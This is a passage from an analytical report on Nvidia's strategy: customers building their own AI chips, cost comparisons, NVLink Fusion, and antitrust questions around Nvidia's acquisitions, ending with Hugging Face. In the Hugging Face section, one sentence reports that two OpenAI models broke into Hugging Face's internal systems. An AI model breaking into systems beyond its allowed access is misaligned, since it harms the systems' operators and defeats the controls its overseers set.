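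Lilly has little reason to fear that Nvidia will become a drug company. Developing a medicine takes years of clinical trials and usually fails, and designing chips doesn't prepare a company for it. But Nvidia's free models could reduce what drug companies will pay for specialised design software. The companies that sell this software often use Nvidia's GPUs, and most are too small to design their own chips if they start to see Nvidia as a competitor.

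## Customers that build their own chips

Nvidia's largest customers are big enough to design their own chips. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all use their own accelerators, and OpenAI plans to start by the end of 2026. Google already sells its chips to other companies and Amazon is about to, so some of Nvidia's customers compete with it more openly than it competes with them.

### How far each company has got

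| Company | Accelerator | Main users | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Google, Anthropic, Meta and others | Makes Google the largest owner of AI computing |
| Amazon | Trainium | Amazon, Anthropic | Millions of chips |
| Microsoft | Maia | Microsoft | Far fewer than Google or Amazon |
| Meta | MTIA | Meta | Far fewer than Google or Amazon |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño | OpenAI | First use due in late 2026 |

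Google designed its first TPUs more than a decade ago for its own voice recognition and translation, according to Vahdat (2026) in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. For years, outsiders could only rent them in Google's cloud. Google now also places TPUs in customers' own data centres and has nearly 100 customers. Meta is among those with TPUs on their own premises, Tom's Hardware reports in *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Oracle will rent out TPUs from 2027, the first rival cloud to do so, according to Hale (2026) in *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'*.

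Anthropic is by far the largest known outside customer for Google's TPUs. Parekh counts about $400 billion of TPU-related spending in Anthropic's filing to go public, or half of its computing commitments. Of that, $161.2 billion is for five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom, Google's design partner. The total is generous because it also includes $114.5 billion promised to Google Cloud, some of which may not be for TPUs, and $125 billion to $150 billion that is only Anthropic's estimate of what it could spend between 2028 and 2031.

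Amazon's chip business brings in more than $25 billion a year at its current rate (Chen, 2026, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*). That figure covers general-purpose processors as well as Trainium, and Nvidia's data-centre business takes in as much in three weeks. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to sell Trainium3 to outside data centres in 2027.

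Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, leaves Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA out of its totals and notes that both companies make far fewer chips than Google or Amazon. Meta developed MTIA largely for ranking posts and advertisements. Its decision to buy TPUs as well suggests that MTIA can't yet do everything Meta needs.

OpenAI developed Jalapeño with Broadcom. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's chip team, previously worked on TPUs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026), a Bloomberg story.

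Nvidia's chips still provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Nvidia's share of spending on AI chips is higher because its chips cost more for the same computing power. This price difference is the main reason for customers to build their own chips.

### Make or buy

In their April interview, Patel told Huang that a custom chip "just needs to be not more than 70% worse" than Nvidia's, because Nvidia's gross margin is about 70 percent. Huang questioned how much customers would really save, since companies such as Broadcom, which help them design their chips, have margins of about 65 percent.

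Suppose a chip costs 30 to make. At a gross margin of 70 percent, Nvidia sells it for 100. A design partner with a margin of 65 percent sells the same chip for 30/0.35, or about 86. The customer saves 14, so its chip can be up to 14 percent slower before Nvidia's becomes the better buy. Patel's figure of 70 percent would be right only if the customer could get the chip for what it costs to make.

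The customer also has to pay for the design. If Nvidia's chip sells for $30,000 and each generation of the custom chip costs $1 billion to design (both assumptions), the result depends heavily on how many chips the customer needs:

| Chips made | Design cost per chip | Performance needed to break even, partner's margin 65% | Performance needed to break even, partner's margin 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
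| 100,000 | $10,000 | 19% better than Nvidia's | Up to 7% worse |
| 250,000 | $4,000 | Up to 1% worse | Up to 27% worse |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000 | Up to 11% worse | Up to 37% worse |
| 2,000,000 | $500 | Up to 13% worse | Up to 38% worse |

Epoch AI is fairly confident that Amazon shipped more than 2 million Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025. Spread over that many chips, the design cost hardly matters to Amazon. It matters much more to Microsoft and Meta, and to OpenAI, which is only starting to build its own chips.

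Slower chips also need more buildings and power for the same amount of computing. By the figures Huang gave Stratechery, land, power and the building cost about 40 for every 100 spent on equipment. If each chip needs the same space and electricity, the total is 126 for the custom chip and 140 for Nvidia's, so the custom chip can be only 10 percent slower before it loses its cost advantage. Even for a customer that paid no margin, the totals would be 70 and 140, so its chip could be 50 percent slower, rather than the 70 percent that equipment costs alone would allow.

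Huang's 65 percent figure is probably too high for the largest buyers. Broadcom told investors in 2025 that custom accelerators were reducing its overall gross margin. A large customer can also buy memory directly to avoid a design partner's markup on it.

Huang's argument has a bigger weakness, which is that it assumes both chips cost the same to make. A company that knows exactly what its chip will do can leave out a lot. Epoch AI estimates chip prices and compares each chip's peak speed with that of an H100. Dividing one by the other gives the price of one H100's worth of computing:

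| Chip | Estimated price | Peak speed (H100 = 1) | Price per H100's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1.00 | $25,000 |
| Google TPU v5p | $6,000 | 0.46 | $13,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |

These figures make the custom chips look better than they are. The TPU prices are what Google pays partners such as Broadcom, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so they exclude the cost of Google's own engineers. Peak speed also doesn't measure useful work. The TPU v6e has 32 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, so a large model has to be spread over more chips. Epoch AI is also least confident in its Trainium estimates. But the gap is much wider than 14 percent. Even if the TPU v5p did a third less useful work than its peak speed implies, the equivalent of one H100 would cost $19,500, still 22 percent less than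 Nvidia's chip.

### Huang's challenge

Huang told Patel that no platform could beat Nvidia's on performance relative to total cost, which includes buying and running the machines. As evidence, he pointed to InferenceMAX, a public benchmark run by the research firm SemiAnalysis, and said, "TPU won't come, Trainium won't come."

SemiAnalysis has since added Google's and Amazon's chips to the benchmark, now called InferenceX. In September, it found that Google's TPUv7 delivered up to 50 percent better performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 on a Qwen model (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, *The Iron(wood) Throne*, 2026). Amazon's Trainium3 followed in November, in a test that replays long sessions with coding agents. It led Nvidia's GB300 system by 4 percent and delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar, though Nvidia's system started its answers sooner (EconoTimes, *AWS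 Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark*, 2026). In *AWS Challenger*, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) attribute the result to the chip's design as well as Amazon's low costs.

Nvidia can reasonably object that these results were preliminary and didn't include Vera Rubin, its newest system, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*. Nvidia had already shipped $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems by late October, according to Tunguz. Amazon will presumably also want a profit from outside buyers, so they would save less than Amazon does. *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis's engineers liked Trainium3 but found its software "nowhere close" to CUDA's maturity. Huang may therefore be right about Nvidia's latest hardware, but he was wrong that his rivals would avoid the comparison.

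### "100% Anthropic"

Patel asked why Anthropic had just signed a deal for several gigawatts of TPUs if Nvidia's chips were the best value. Huang replied that Anthropic was "a unique instance, not a trend," and that without it neither TPUs nor Trainium would be growing.

Huang's claim was wrong when he made it if he meant all TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Google received TPUs equivalent to about 84,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2023 and 283,000 a year later. Google rented some of them to Anthropic, but Anthropic was a much smaller company then, and Google was training and running Gemini on TPUs throughout. The claim makes more sense if he meant only growth from outside customers.

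Even then, it looks weaker now. Besides Meta and Oracle, OpenAI now intends to buy TPUs, according to The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* and Bloomberg. Both reports rely on an anonymous source, and neither gives the terms. But Parekh notes that OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to lead the adaptation of its best models to TPUs, for training as well as inference. OpenAI rented TPUs in 2025 and then said it had no current plans to use them, so the deal could still fall through.

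Huang also told Patel that OpenAI was "vastly Nvidia", and that still seems to be true. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia's chips. Huang wrote in August that OpenAI had committed to spending roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030.

Anthropic may also still account for most of outsiders' spending on TPUs. Alphabet, Google's parent company, doesn't publish the figure, and many of its nearly 100 customers could be small. Huang may therefore be right about the dependence on one customer, but other large buyers are following Anthropic, so it is hard to call Anthropic unique.

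### Google as supplier and competitor

Google already competes with its chip customers, something Nvidia has avoided. It sells chips and cloud services to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models compete with Gemini, and it sells TPUs to Oracle, a competing cloud provider. Amazon is moving in the same direction and released an open-weight model called Ergo in December.

So far this hasn't kept customers away. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103 percent to $30.7 billion in the quarter to September 2026, and its operating income tripled to $11.1 billion. Alphabet said sales of TPU systems contributed meaningfully to the growth. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said in September that its TPU sales were twice those of the nearest hyperscaler, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026).

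Google's success suggests that customers will buy from a competitor if the price is good enough, which weakens the case for Nvidia's restraint. But most of Google's customers are adding a second supplier. If OpenAI buys TPUs, it depends less on Nvidia and can go back if Google treats it badly. Neoclouds with only Nvidia's GPUs would have no other supplier to turn to if Nvidia treated them badly. The chip shortage also makes labs less choosy, so Google's sales will be better evidence once labs can get all the chips they want.

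The form of the deal also affects how much control Google has over its TPUs. Google can't take back a TPU that Meta has installed in its own data centre and use it for Gemini. It has more control over capacity it rents out, at least when the contract ends. Google also decides who gets the next generation first, and it has a strong reason to favour itself. In July it was still keeping most TPUs for its own use, as Ghoshal (2026) reported in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*.

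As TPUs and Trainium become easier to buy, Nvidia would do less harm to its customers if it opened a cloud service, because they could buy chips elsewhere. Nvidia would also risk losing more sales, so it has more to gain by staying out of the cloud business.

### NVLink Fusion

Nvidia has also found a way to earn money from customers that build their own chips. In May 2025 it announced NVLink Fusion, which opens its NVLink connection to other companies' processors. A company can use it in either of two ways:

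- It can connect its own general-purpose processor to Nvidia's GPUs. Intel and Qualcomm have both announced plans to do this.
- It can connect its own accelerators to one another through Nvidia's switches. The designer adds a small Nvidia component to the chip's package, which lets the accelerator exchange data over NVLink and fit into a rack like Nvidia's.

The second option saves a chip designer years of work on networking and racks. Amazon said in December 2025 that Trainium4 would support NVLink Fusion. Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027 and could have ten times the computing power of Trainium3, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026).

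When a customer uses NVLink Fusion to connect its own accelerators, Nvidia sells the networking but not the GPUs. Suppose Nvidia makes a profit of 70 on a GPU and 10 on the networking that goes with it. If the customer would have built its own accelerator anyway, NVLink Fusion adds 10 to Nvidia's profit. If the customer would otherwise have bought the GPU, Nvidia's profit falls from 80 to 10. Nvidia therefore gains overall only if more than seven in every eight of these accelerators would have replaced its GPUs even without NVLink Fusion.

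That seems plausible for Amazon, which has been making accelerators for years. It's less certain for a company that has never built one and might start because Nvidia has made it easier. Google doesn't need NVLink Fusion because TPUs have their own connection. Several of Nvidia's customers and competitors also support UALink, an open standard meant to do the same job without Nvidia.

NVLink Fusion resembles Intel's strategy of controlling interfaces and letting others build products that connect to them. It also gives Nvidia a new kind of influence over competitors, because a company that designs its rack around NVLink will need Nvidia's switches and cooperation for the next generation.

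### Did Nvidia push its customers into making chips?

If fear of competing with Nvidia were the main reason for custom chips, customers should have started making them after Nvidia entered their markets. Mostly they started before:

| Year | Customers' chips | Nvidia's moves up the stack |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Google starts using TPUs; Amazon buys the chip designer Annapurna Labs | |
| 2018 | Amazon announces Inferentia, its first AI accelerator | |
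| 2020 | Amazon announces Trainium; Meta designs its first MTIA | |
| 2023 | Microsoft announces Maia | DGX Cloud; investment in CoreWeave |
| 2025 | OpenAI and Broadcom announce their chip | DGX Cloud shrinks; Nemotron 3 |
| 2026 | Google sells TPUs widely; Amazon plans to sell Trainium | Revenue sharing with neoclouds; agreement to buy Hugging Face |

Microsoft announced its Maia chip eight months after Nvidia launched DGX Cloud, but chips take years to design, so Microsoft must have started work on Maia before the launch. Only OpenAI's chip programme clearly began after the launch. OpenAI had good reasons besides DGX Cloud to want its own chip, since it was spending enormous sums on GPUs and couldn't get enough of them.

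Meta also designed its own chip, MTIA, although it had no cloud business at the time for DGX Cloud to threaten, and Tesla designed one for its cars. High prices, scarce supply and the wish for a chip that fits the company's own software explain all of these programmes, whereas fear of Nvidia as a competitor could explain only some of them.

The order of events doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Nvidia's moves may have persuaded companies to spend more on programmes they already had, and customers may have anticipated those moves. But if DGX Cloud had been an important motive for building chips, that motive should have weakened when Nvidia gave up most of the service in 2025. Instead, Google and Amazon expanded their chip businesses faster than ever. Nvidia's support for neoclouds could have replaced DGX Cloud as a motive, although Google and Amazon would have wanted to sell more chips in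 any case.

Customers' chips are probably influencing Nvidia's strategy too, by pushing the company up the stack. Its support for neoclouds is one example. Van Rooyen (2026), in *Nvidia's best customers are becoming its biggest threat*, similarly interprets Nvidia's bid for Hugging Face as a defence against customers that build their own chips.

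## Acquisitions of companies that rivals and customers rely on

Nvidia has bought or tried to buy several companies that its competitors and customers depended on, most recently Hugging Face. The owner of such a company can decide how well its products work with other companies' chips. Nvidia has usually promised to keep the products open to everyone, and competition authorities have disagreed about how much to rely on such promises.

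| Company | What it supplied | Announced | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellanox | Networking for data centres | March 2019 | $6.9 billion | Completed in April 2020 |
| Arm | Processor designs | September 2020 | $40 billion | Abandoned in February 2022 |
| Run:ai | Software that shares out GPUs | April 2024 | About $700 million, by press reports | Completed in December 2024 |
| SchedMD | Support and development for Slurm, a job scheduler | December 2025 | Not published | Completed |
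| Groq | Chips for running AI models | December 2025 | $17 billion to $20 billion | A licence and a round of hiring |
| Hugging Face | The main site for sharing open-weight models | September 2026 | $12.93 billion | Expected to close in the first half of 2027 |

### Mellanox and China's conditions

Mellanox, an Israeli company, made the adapters, switches and cables that connect servers in a data centre. Many supercomputers used its InfiniBand equipment, including some without any Nvidia GPUs. After Nvidia bought Mellanox, a company that built a machine around another firm's accelerators might have to buy its network from Nvidia. Nvidia could also require GPU buyers to buy its networking equipment, or make that equipment work less well with other accelerators. Mellanox held confidential details of chips that competed with Nvidia's, because it needed them to make its equipment compatible.

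The European Commission cleared the deal in December 2019 without conditions. China approved it in April 2020 with conditions that were to last at least six years. In the Chinese market, Nvidia had to:

- sell GPUs and Mellanox equipment separately, and treat customers who bought only one of them no worse;
- supply both on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms;
- keep its GPUs compatible with other companies' networking, and Mellanox's networking compatible with other accelerators;
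- protect confidential information from other hardware makers.

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips, and Nvidia designed weaker versions of its chips for China. The Chinese authority opened an investigation in December 2024 and announced a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken both the conditions and China's antimonopoly law. According to a summary of Nvidia's annual report by Game Industry Library (2026), the finding concerned Nvidia's compliance with US export controls, which had forced it to sell degraded products in China.

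If that is the whole basis for the finding, Nvidia could have satisfied the Chinese authority only by breaking American law. The finding is therefore poor evidence that Nvidia bundled its products or disabled a competitor's products, and better evidence that a government can use an old merger condition for purposes nobody had in mind when Nvidia accepted it.

Chinese law allows fines of up to 10 percent of a year's sales. Nvidia's sales in China and Hong Kong were $19.7 billion in the year to January 2026 (The Energy Mag, *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales*, 2026). A fine based on those sales would be at most about $2 billion, less than three days of Nvidia's current profit. Restrictions on its business in China could cost it more.

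Mellanox turned out to be a very good purchase. Nvidia's networking revenue was $8.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025 alone, although that includes NVLink, which Nvidia developed itself. Competitors and customers, including AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Meta and Microsoft, responded by founding the Ultra Ethernet Consortium in 2023 to develop an alternative by adapting Ethernet, an open standard, to AI. Bundling also remains a concern, and the US Justice Department is asking about it as part of a wider inquiry into Nvidia.

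### Arm, the neutral licensor

Many of Nvidia's competitors license processor designs from Arm. In 2020, Nvidia agreed to buy Arm from the Japanese investment group SoftBank. In December 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop the deal.

In its complaint, the Commission argued that licensees shared their plans with Arm because Arm did not compete with them. Nvidia, however, competed with them in driver-assistance systems for cars, processors for cloud servers, and networking chips that take work off a server's main processor. As Arm's owner, it could refuse licences, delay new designs or use what licensees had told Arm. The Commission also feared that Arm would stop developing features that didn't suit Nvidia.

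An owner of Arm would have had a much stronger incentive to foreclose rivals than a GPU supplier with its own cloud, because Arm's royalties are so small. Suppose Arm earns $50 on each server processor a licensee sells, and Nvidia makes $500 in profit on a competing processor. Refusing the licence would be profitable if Nvidia won more than 10 percent of the sales the licensee lost. In the earlier example of a cloud run by Nvidia, the threshold was about 68 percent. Existing licences would have protected Arm's customers for a time, but not for designs they hadn't yet licensed.

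Nvidia promised to keep Arm's licensing open and to treat all licensees alike. Qualcomm still objected, and Google and Microsoft reportedly did too. Britain's competition authority concluded in August 2021 that Nvidia's promises about its future conduct would not resolve its competition concerns. Nvidia and SoftBank gave up the acquisition in February 2022, and SoftBank kept the $1.25 billion that Nvidia had paid in advance.

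Nvidia kept a 20-year licence, so it could build processors on Arm's technology without owning Arm. Arm's other licensees had four more years with a supplier that sold no chips. Arm now sells its own chips but isn't owned by Nvidia, so these licensees face a milder version of the conflict that the Commission feared.

### Run:ai and SchedMD

Both Run:ai and SchedMD made software that decides which job runs on which machine.

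Run:ai, an Israeli start-up, sold its software to companies whose teams shared a set of GPUs. If one team has 40 GPUs and is using only 10, the software can lend the other 30 to another team and return them when the first team needs them. It can also divide one GPU among several small jobs. Customers get more work out of the GPUs they own and may need to buy fewer, so some people suspected that Nvidia might want to discontinue the product. But Nvidia also gains when its GPUs do more useful work, especially while it can't make enough of them.

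Run:ai's sales were too small for its acquisition by Nvidia to require a review by the European Commission, but Italy had the power to examine smaller deals and referred this one to Brussels. Nvidia has challenged the referral in the EU's General Court. The Commission considered Nvidia likely to be dominant in data-centre GPUs, and examined whether Nvidia could make those GPUs work less well with software that competed with Run:ai. It cleared the deal without conditions in December 2024 because it found that Run:ai did not have a strong position and that customers could still choose other software compatible with Nvidia's hardware, or write their own.

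AMD lost little directly, because Run:ai's software worked only with Nvidia's GPUs at the time. When Nvidia completed the purchase, Run:ai said it would make its software open source so that it could support other hardware. In April 2025 Nvidia published the part that schedules jobs, called KAI Scheduler, under a permissive licence. Nvidia still sells the full platform.

SchedMD's position was different because Slurm was already widely used with every major make of accelerator. Slurm is an open-source program that began at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the early 2000s. A user asks for, say, 64 GPUs for ten hours, and Slurm queues the job until enough suitable machines are free. More than half of the world's 100 fastest supercomputers use it, as do many AI companies. SchedMD employed Slurm's main developers and sold support for it.

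AI specialists worried that Nvidia could restrict access to Slurm, and Nvidia promised to keep it open source and neutral between hardware vendors. The Justice Department has examined both the SchedMD and Run:ai purchases, according to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, which relays a Reuters report. Apparently because of the SchedMD purchase, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the US Energy and Defense departments how much they depended on Nvidia and whether they had assessed the security risks. She argued that Nvidia could gain too much control over critical software for government supercomputers (AllMind AI).

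Nvidia can't withdraw existing versions of Slurm, because their licence lets anyone copy and change them. A more realistic danger is that it could delay support for rivals' chips. Slurm has separate components for detecting Nvidia's, AMD's and Intel's GPUs. If support for a new AMD chip arrived six months after support for a new Nvidia chip, a laboratory might postpone buying AMD's. AMD could write the missing component itself, but Nvidia's employees would decide when to include it in the official version. AMD or a group of laboratories could also start their own version, but they would need engineers who know the program well, and many of those now work for Nvidia.

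### Groq, a competitor that Nvidia didn't formally buy

Groq designed its own accelerator, so the main worry about this deal was that Nvidia was removing a competitor. Groq's chip, the language processing unit or LPU, keeps a model's parameters in very fast on-chip memory, which lets it generate tokens quickly. But each chip has little of this memory. Groq's first chip had about 230 megabytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each needed more than 300 chips.

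On 24 December 2025 Nvidia and Groq announced that Nvidia would take a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hire many of its key employees, including its founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra. About 90 percent of Groq's staff were moving to Nvidia, according to reports at the time. Groq continued as a separate company and kept its cloud service.

Most news reports put the price of the Groq deal at $20 billion. Nvidia's annual report, as described by The Energy Mag, gives $13.0 billion paid at closing and $4.0 billion, including interest, due within a year. The other $3 billion may be pay for the people who moved to Nvidia, which accounting rules usually treat separately, but Nvidia hasn't explained the difference. Nvidia's accounts show $2.9 billion in payments to Groq in the six months to July 2026.

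A company that buys shares or assets worth more than about $130 million generally has to notify the US authorities and wait, usually for 30 days, before completing the deal. An exclusive licence can count as an asset because only the buyer can use the technology, but a non-exclusive licence usually doesn't, and neither does hiring staff. Nvidia could therefore license Groq's technology non-exclusively and hire most of its staff without giving the notice required to buy the company.

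Warren and Blumenthal (2026), both US senators, argued in a letter to Huang that Nvidia had bought Groq "in all but name". They cited a federal rule under which authorities disregard any device used to avoid merger reporting and look at the substance of the deal. They wrote that another company could still license Groq's technology but would get less value from it because the people who could improve it had left. Nvidia had used the same structure in September 2025 for Enfabrica, a start-up that connects AI chips. A month before the Groq letter, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) had asked the authorities to act against such deals by large technology companies.

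Nvidia's accounts give the senators some support. The company recorded $14.4 billion of goodwill from the deal and valued Groq's developed technology at $2.5 billion. Goodwill is the part of a price that exceeds the value of the separate assets. US accounting rules allow it only when a company acquires a business, so for accounting purposes Nvidia acquired one. Competition law has its own definitions, so this doesn't settle the legal question, but it makes the deal harder to describe as an ordinary licence. Journalists also disagree about whether to count the deal as an acquisition. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, ranked Hugging Face as Nvidia's largest acquisition, while Gizmodo ranked it second to Groq.

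The Justice Department began examining the deal soon after the announcement and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, citing the New York Times. An Nvidia spokesperson called Groq's story "a prime example of the American system working as designed". Nvidia can also point out that Groq still exists, that it may license its technology to others, and that its engineers were free to change jobs. As Stanciuc notes, all of this can be true even if Groq can no longer compete as it did.

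British practice suggests that an authority can treat such a deal as a merger whatever its form. In 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection, an AI start-up, counted as a merger because Microsoft had hired most of its staff and taken a licence. It then cleared the deal because it found no serious harm to competition. American officials could likewise establish that a deal is a merger and still have to show that customers were harmed.

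The senators' best evidence of harm is that OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips for some of its inference, and that the talks ended after the deal. OpenAI later agreed to buy 3 gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia. But in January 2026 OpenAI also signed a contract worth more than $10 billion with Cerebras, another maker of fast inference chips, so it still had an alternative. Groq was also small, and had reportedly cut its 2025 revenue forecast to about $500 million.

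Nvidia has used Groq's technology rather than shelving it. It announced a product based on Groq's design in March 2026 and had it in full production by August. Groq alone could hardly have reached Nvidia's customers that fast. But the deal is hard to justify under Huang's rule, since Groq was already designing and selling the chips. A better argument for the deal is that a GPU and an LPU work best when one company designs them to share a job, though Nvidia could probably have arranged that with an independent Groq.

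The Justice Department is unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal, according to Stanciuc, though it could seek fines. The standard penalty for failing to report a merger is a little over $53,000 a day. A full year of fines would total about $19 million, roughly 0.1 percent of what Nvidia paid. A company that expected a long review, or a lawsuit like the one over Arm, might accept such a fine as a business expense.

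### Why Nvidia wants Hugging Face

Hugging Face has far more users than any of the others. According to Huang's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the site. It holds over 3 million models, along with 1 million applications and half a million datasets. Developers typically load a model by giving its name to one of Hugging Face's free software libraries, which downloads the files from Hugging Face's servers. noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* points out that the address of those servers is written into the library as the default. Developers can change it, but most have no reason to.

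The company also hosts private models for businesses and runs models for customers, on machines it rents from cloud providers or through partner companies. Its annual revenue is about $150 million, so Nvidia is paying about 86 times that. Estrada (2026) concludes that Nvidia values the company's strategic position more than its current business.

The exact price of $12,930,300,000 seems to be a joke, since the hugging-face emoji is character number 129303 in Unicode, the standard numbering of text characters. Some reports give a lower figure. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026) separates a base price of about $11.9 billion from up to $1.0 billion in shares for employees who stay.

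Hugging Face once refused $500 million from Nvidia, according to Fortune (2026), and its executives said in January 2026 that its strength came from its neutrality. But by September its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had approached Huang about a sale. Delangue told CNBC that the aim was to keep the platform independent and neutral inside Nvidia, DW reported.

A richer owner could help Hugging Face, which stores models that thousands of companies depend on. In July, two of OpenAI's models broke into its internal systems. Huang promises better reliability, safety and model evaluation. SiliconANGLE argues that most of the tools around open-weight models are not yet good enough for large companies, and that spending money on the tools would help adoption whichever chips the models run on.

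It's less clear that the owner had to be Nvidia. Salesforce, a maker of business software, reportedly also wanted to buy Hugging Face, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). Salesforce sells some AI products but no accelerators, so it would have had less reason to favour one make of chip. Hugging Face might instead have raised money from several investors, as it did in 2023. By Huang's test, Nvidia wasn't needed because the work was already getting done.

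Nvidia has reasons to pay more for Hugging Face than other buyers. Fortune notes that companies usually run the open-weight models they download on Nvidia's GPUs. Fortune also describes the purchase as a return to cloud computing, because Nvidia could run Hugging Face's paid services on cloud capacity it already rents. Nvidia would then be reselling other companies' machines again, as it did with DGX Cloud.

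### What the pledge leaves open

Huang has promised that developers will choose their own models, clouds and computing platforms, and that "NVIDIA compute will not be required" to build on Hugging Face or deploy through it. The site will also keep supporting open models from every developer and accelerators from several manufacturers. These promises are clear, but they mostly cover what Nvidia will allow. Nvidia could keep all of them and still change which options developers see first and which are selected by default.

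Search is one example. With 3 million models on the site, few people look beyond the first page of results. Nvidia already publishes more than 500 models there, and they appear in the same lists as models from Mistral, the Chinese labs and other competitors. If Nvidia changed the ranking formula to favor models with versions tuned for its GPUs, its own Nemotron models would probably rise in the results, even though everyone else's models would still be available.

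Defaults could matter even more. When a customer wants Hugging Face to run a model but doesn't name a partner company, the site can choose one automatically. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70 percent of requests leave the choice to Hugging Face, and that both these and the remaining requests are split equally between partners with Nvidia's GPUs and partners with other chips. Nvidia's hardware then handles half of all requests. If Hugging Face instead sends every automatic request to Nvidia's hardware, the share rises to 85 percent, even though customers can still choose a partner themselves. A biased rule could be hard to recognise, because a neutral rule that picked the fastest partner might also favour Nvidia's hardware.

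Jon Peddie Research argues that neutrality could stop mattering in practice if Nvidia makes deployment on its own hardware easy enough. Nvidia could do this without making anything worse for AMD, simply by adding a button that sets up a model on an Nvidia GPU and leaving AMD to write its own. The button would benefit users, and it would be strange to forbid it, but AMD would need the same access to the page to offer one too.

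The pledge also doesn't cover data about users. Hugging Face can see which models companies download, how fast interest in a new model is growing, and which hardware customers rent for it. Nvidia could use this to decide which model lab to invest in or which start-up's product to copy, or to identify customers who are about to try another chip. Zhu and Liu found that Amazon tended to enter the markets for its sellers' most successful products. Nvidia would have similar information about AI. Public download counts already reveal some of it, but data about private models and customers' hardware choices is more sensitive.

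Microsoft's purchase of GitHub, the main site for sharing code, is the closest precedent. Microsoft paid $7.5 billion in 2018 and promised to keep the site open to every programming language, cloud and operating system. The European Commission cleared the deal without conditions, partly because developers could move elsewhere if Microsoft made the site worse. Microsoft has broadly kept the promise, and the number of developers on GitHub has grown several-fold.

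But in 2021 GitHub introduced Copilot, an AI assistant trained on public code from the site, and some programmers sued. Microsoft had made no promise to keep their code out of AI training, because few people had thought to ask for one when it bought GitHub in 2018. Others could also have copied the public code, so Microsoft didn't need to own GitHub to train on it. Any conflict over Hugging Face could likewise arise from a use of the site that nobody has yet proposed.

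### How much power the site would give Nvidia

Survey data suggest that Hugging Face has moderate influence over large companies. Futurum's *NVIDIA Nears $12.9B Deal for Hugging Face, Escalating AI Ecosystem Strategy* reports that between 27 and 29 percent of enterprises that built their own AI applications obtained models through a hub or marketplace, a share that stayed flat for a year. The share going directly to a model developer grew from 37 to 47 percent. About 14 percent used Hugging Face as a development platform.

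These figures understate Hugging Face's role among researchers and small companies, which the survey wasn't about. They also count purchases, while many people learn about an open-weight model on Hugging Face and then run it somewhere else. Losing prominence on the site would hurt a new lab without a sales force much more than it would hurt OpenAI.

Model developers could leave Hugging Face if Nvidia treated them badly. Morningstar's *Nvidia* considers this unlikely unless Nvidia favours itself. A lab can easily publish its files on several sites at once, but moving its audience is harder because the download instructions in thousands of programs and tutorials refer to Hugging Face. A lab could keep its models there while disliking the owner, so labs staying wouldn't prove that the site was still neutral.

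AMD, Intel and Qualcomm compete with Nvidia but also own shares in Hugging Face, so Nvidia will be paying them for those shares. Google and Amazon also invested in the 2023 round. The payments are too small to compensate any of these companies if the acquisition puts them at a real disadvantage. The round raised $235 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion, so its investors bought about 5 percent of the company. At the base price of $11.9 billion, those shares would be worth about $620 million, divided among all the investors in the round, including Nvidia.

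The large cloud companies can protect themselves better than AMD can. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each offer a catalogue of models on their own cloud, so their customers don't need Hugging Face to find the popular ones. The three companies also supply machines for Hugging Face's paid services. AMD has no catalogue with a comparable audience, and small developers need to see that a model works on AMD's chips before they will consider buying them.

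Commentators on the deal disagree mostly about whether Nvidia's own interests will keep it neutral. Michael Monaghan, an investment manager, told Axios (*Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, 2026) that developers stay because the site is neutral. On that view, Nvidia would reduce the value of its purchase by closing the site. But obvious favouritism would drive developers away much faster than a small change in ranking, so an owner that wanted to keep its audience and sell more GPUs would choose the small change.

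### The Justice Department's questions

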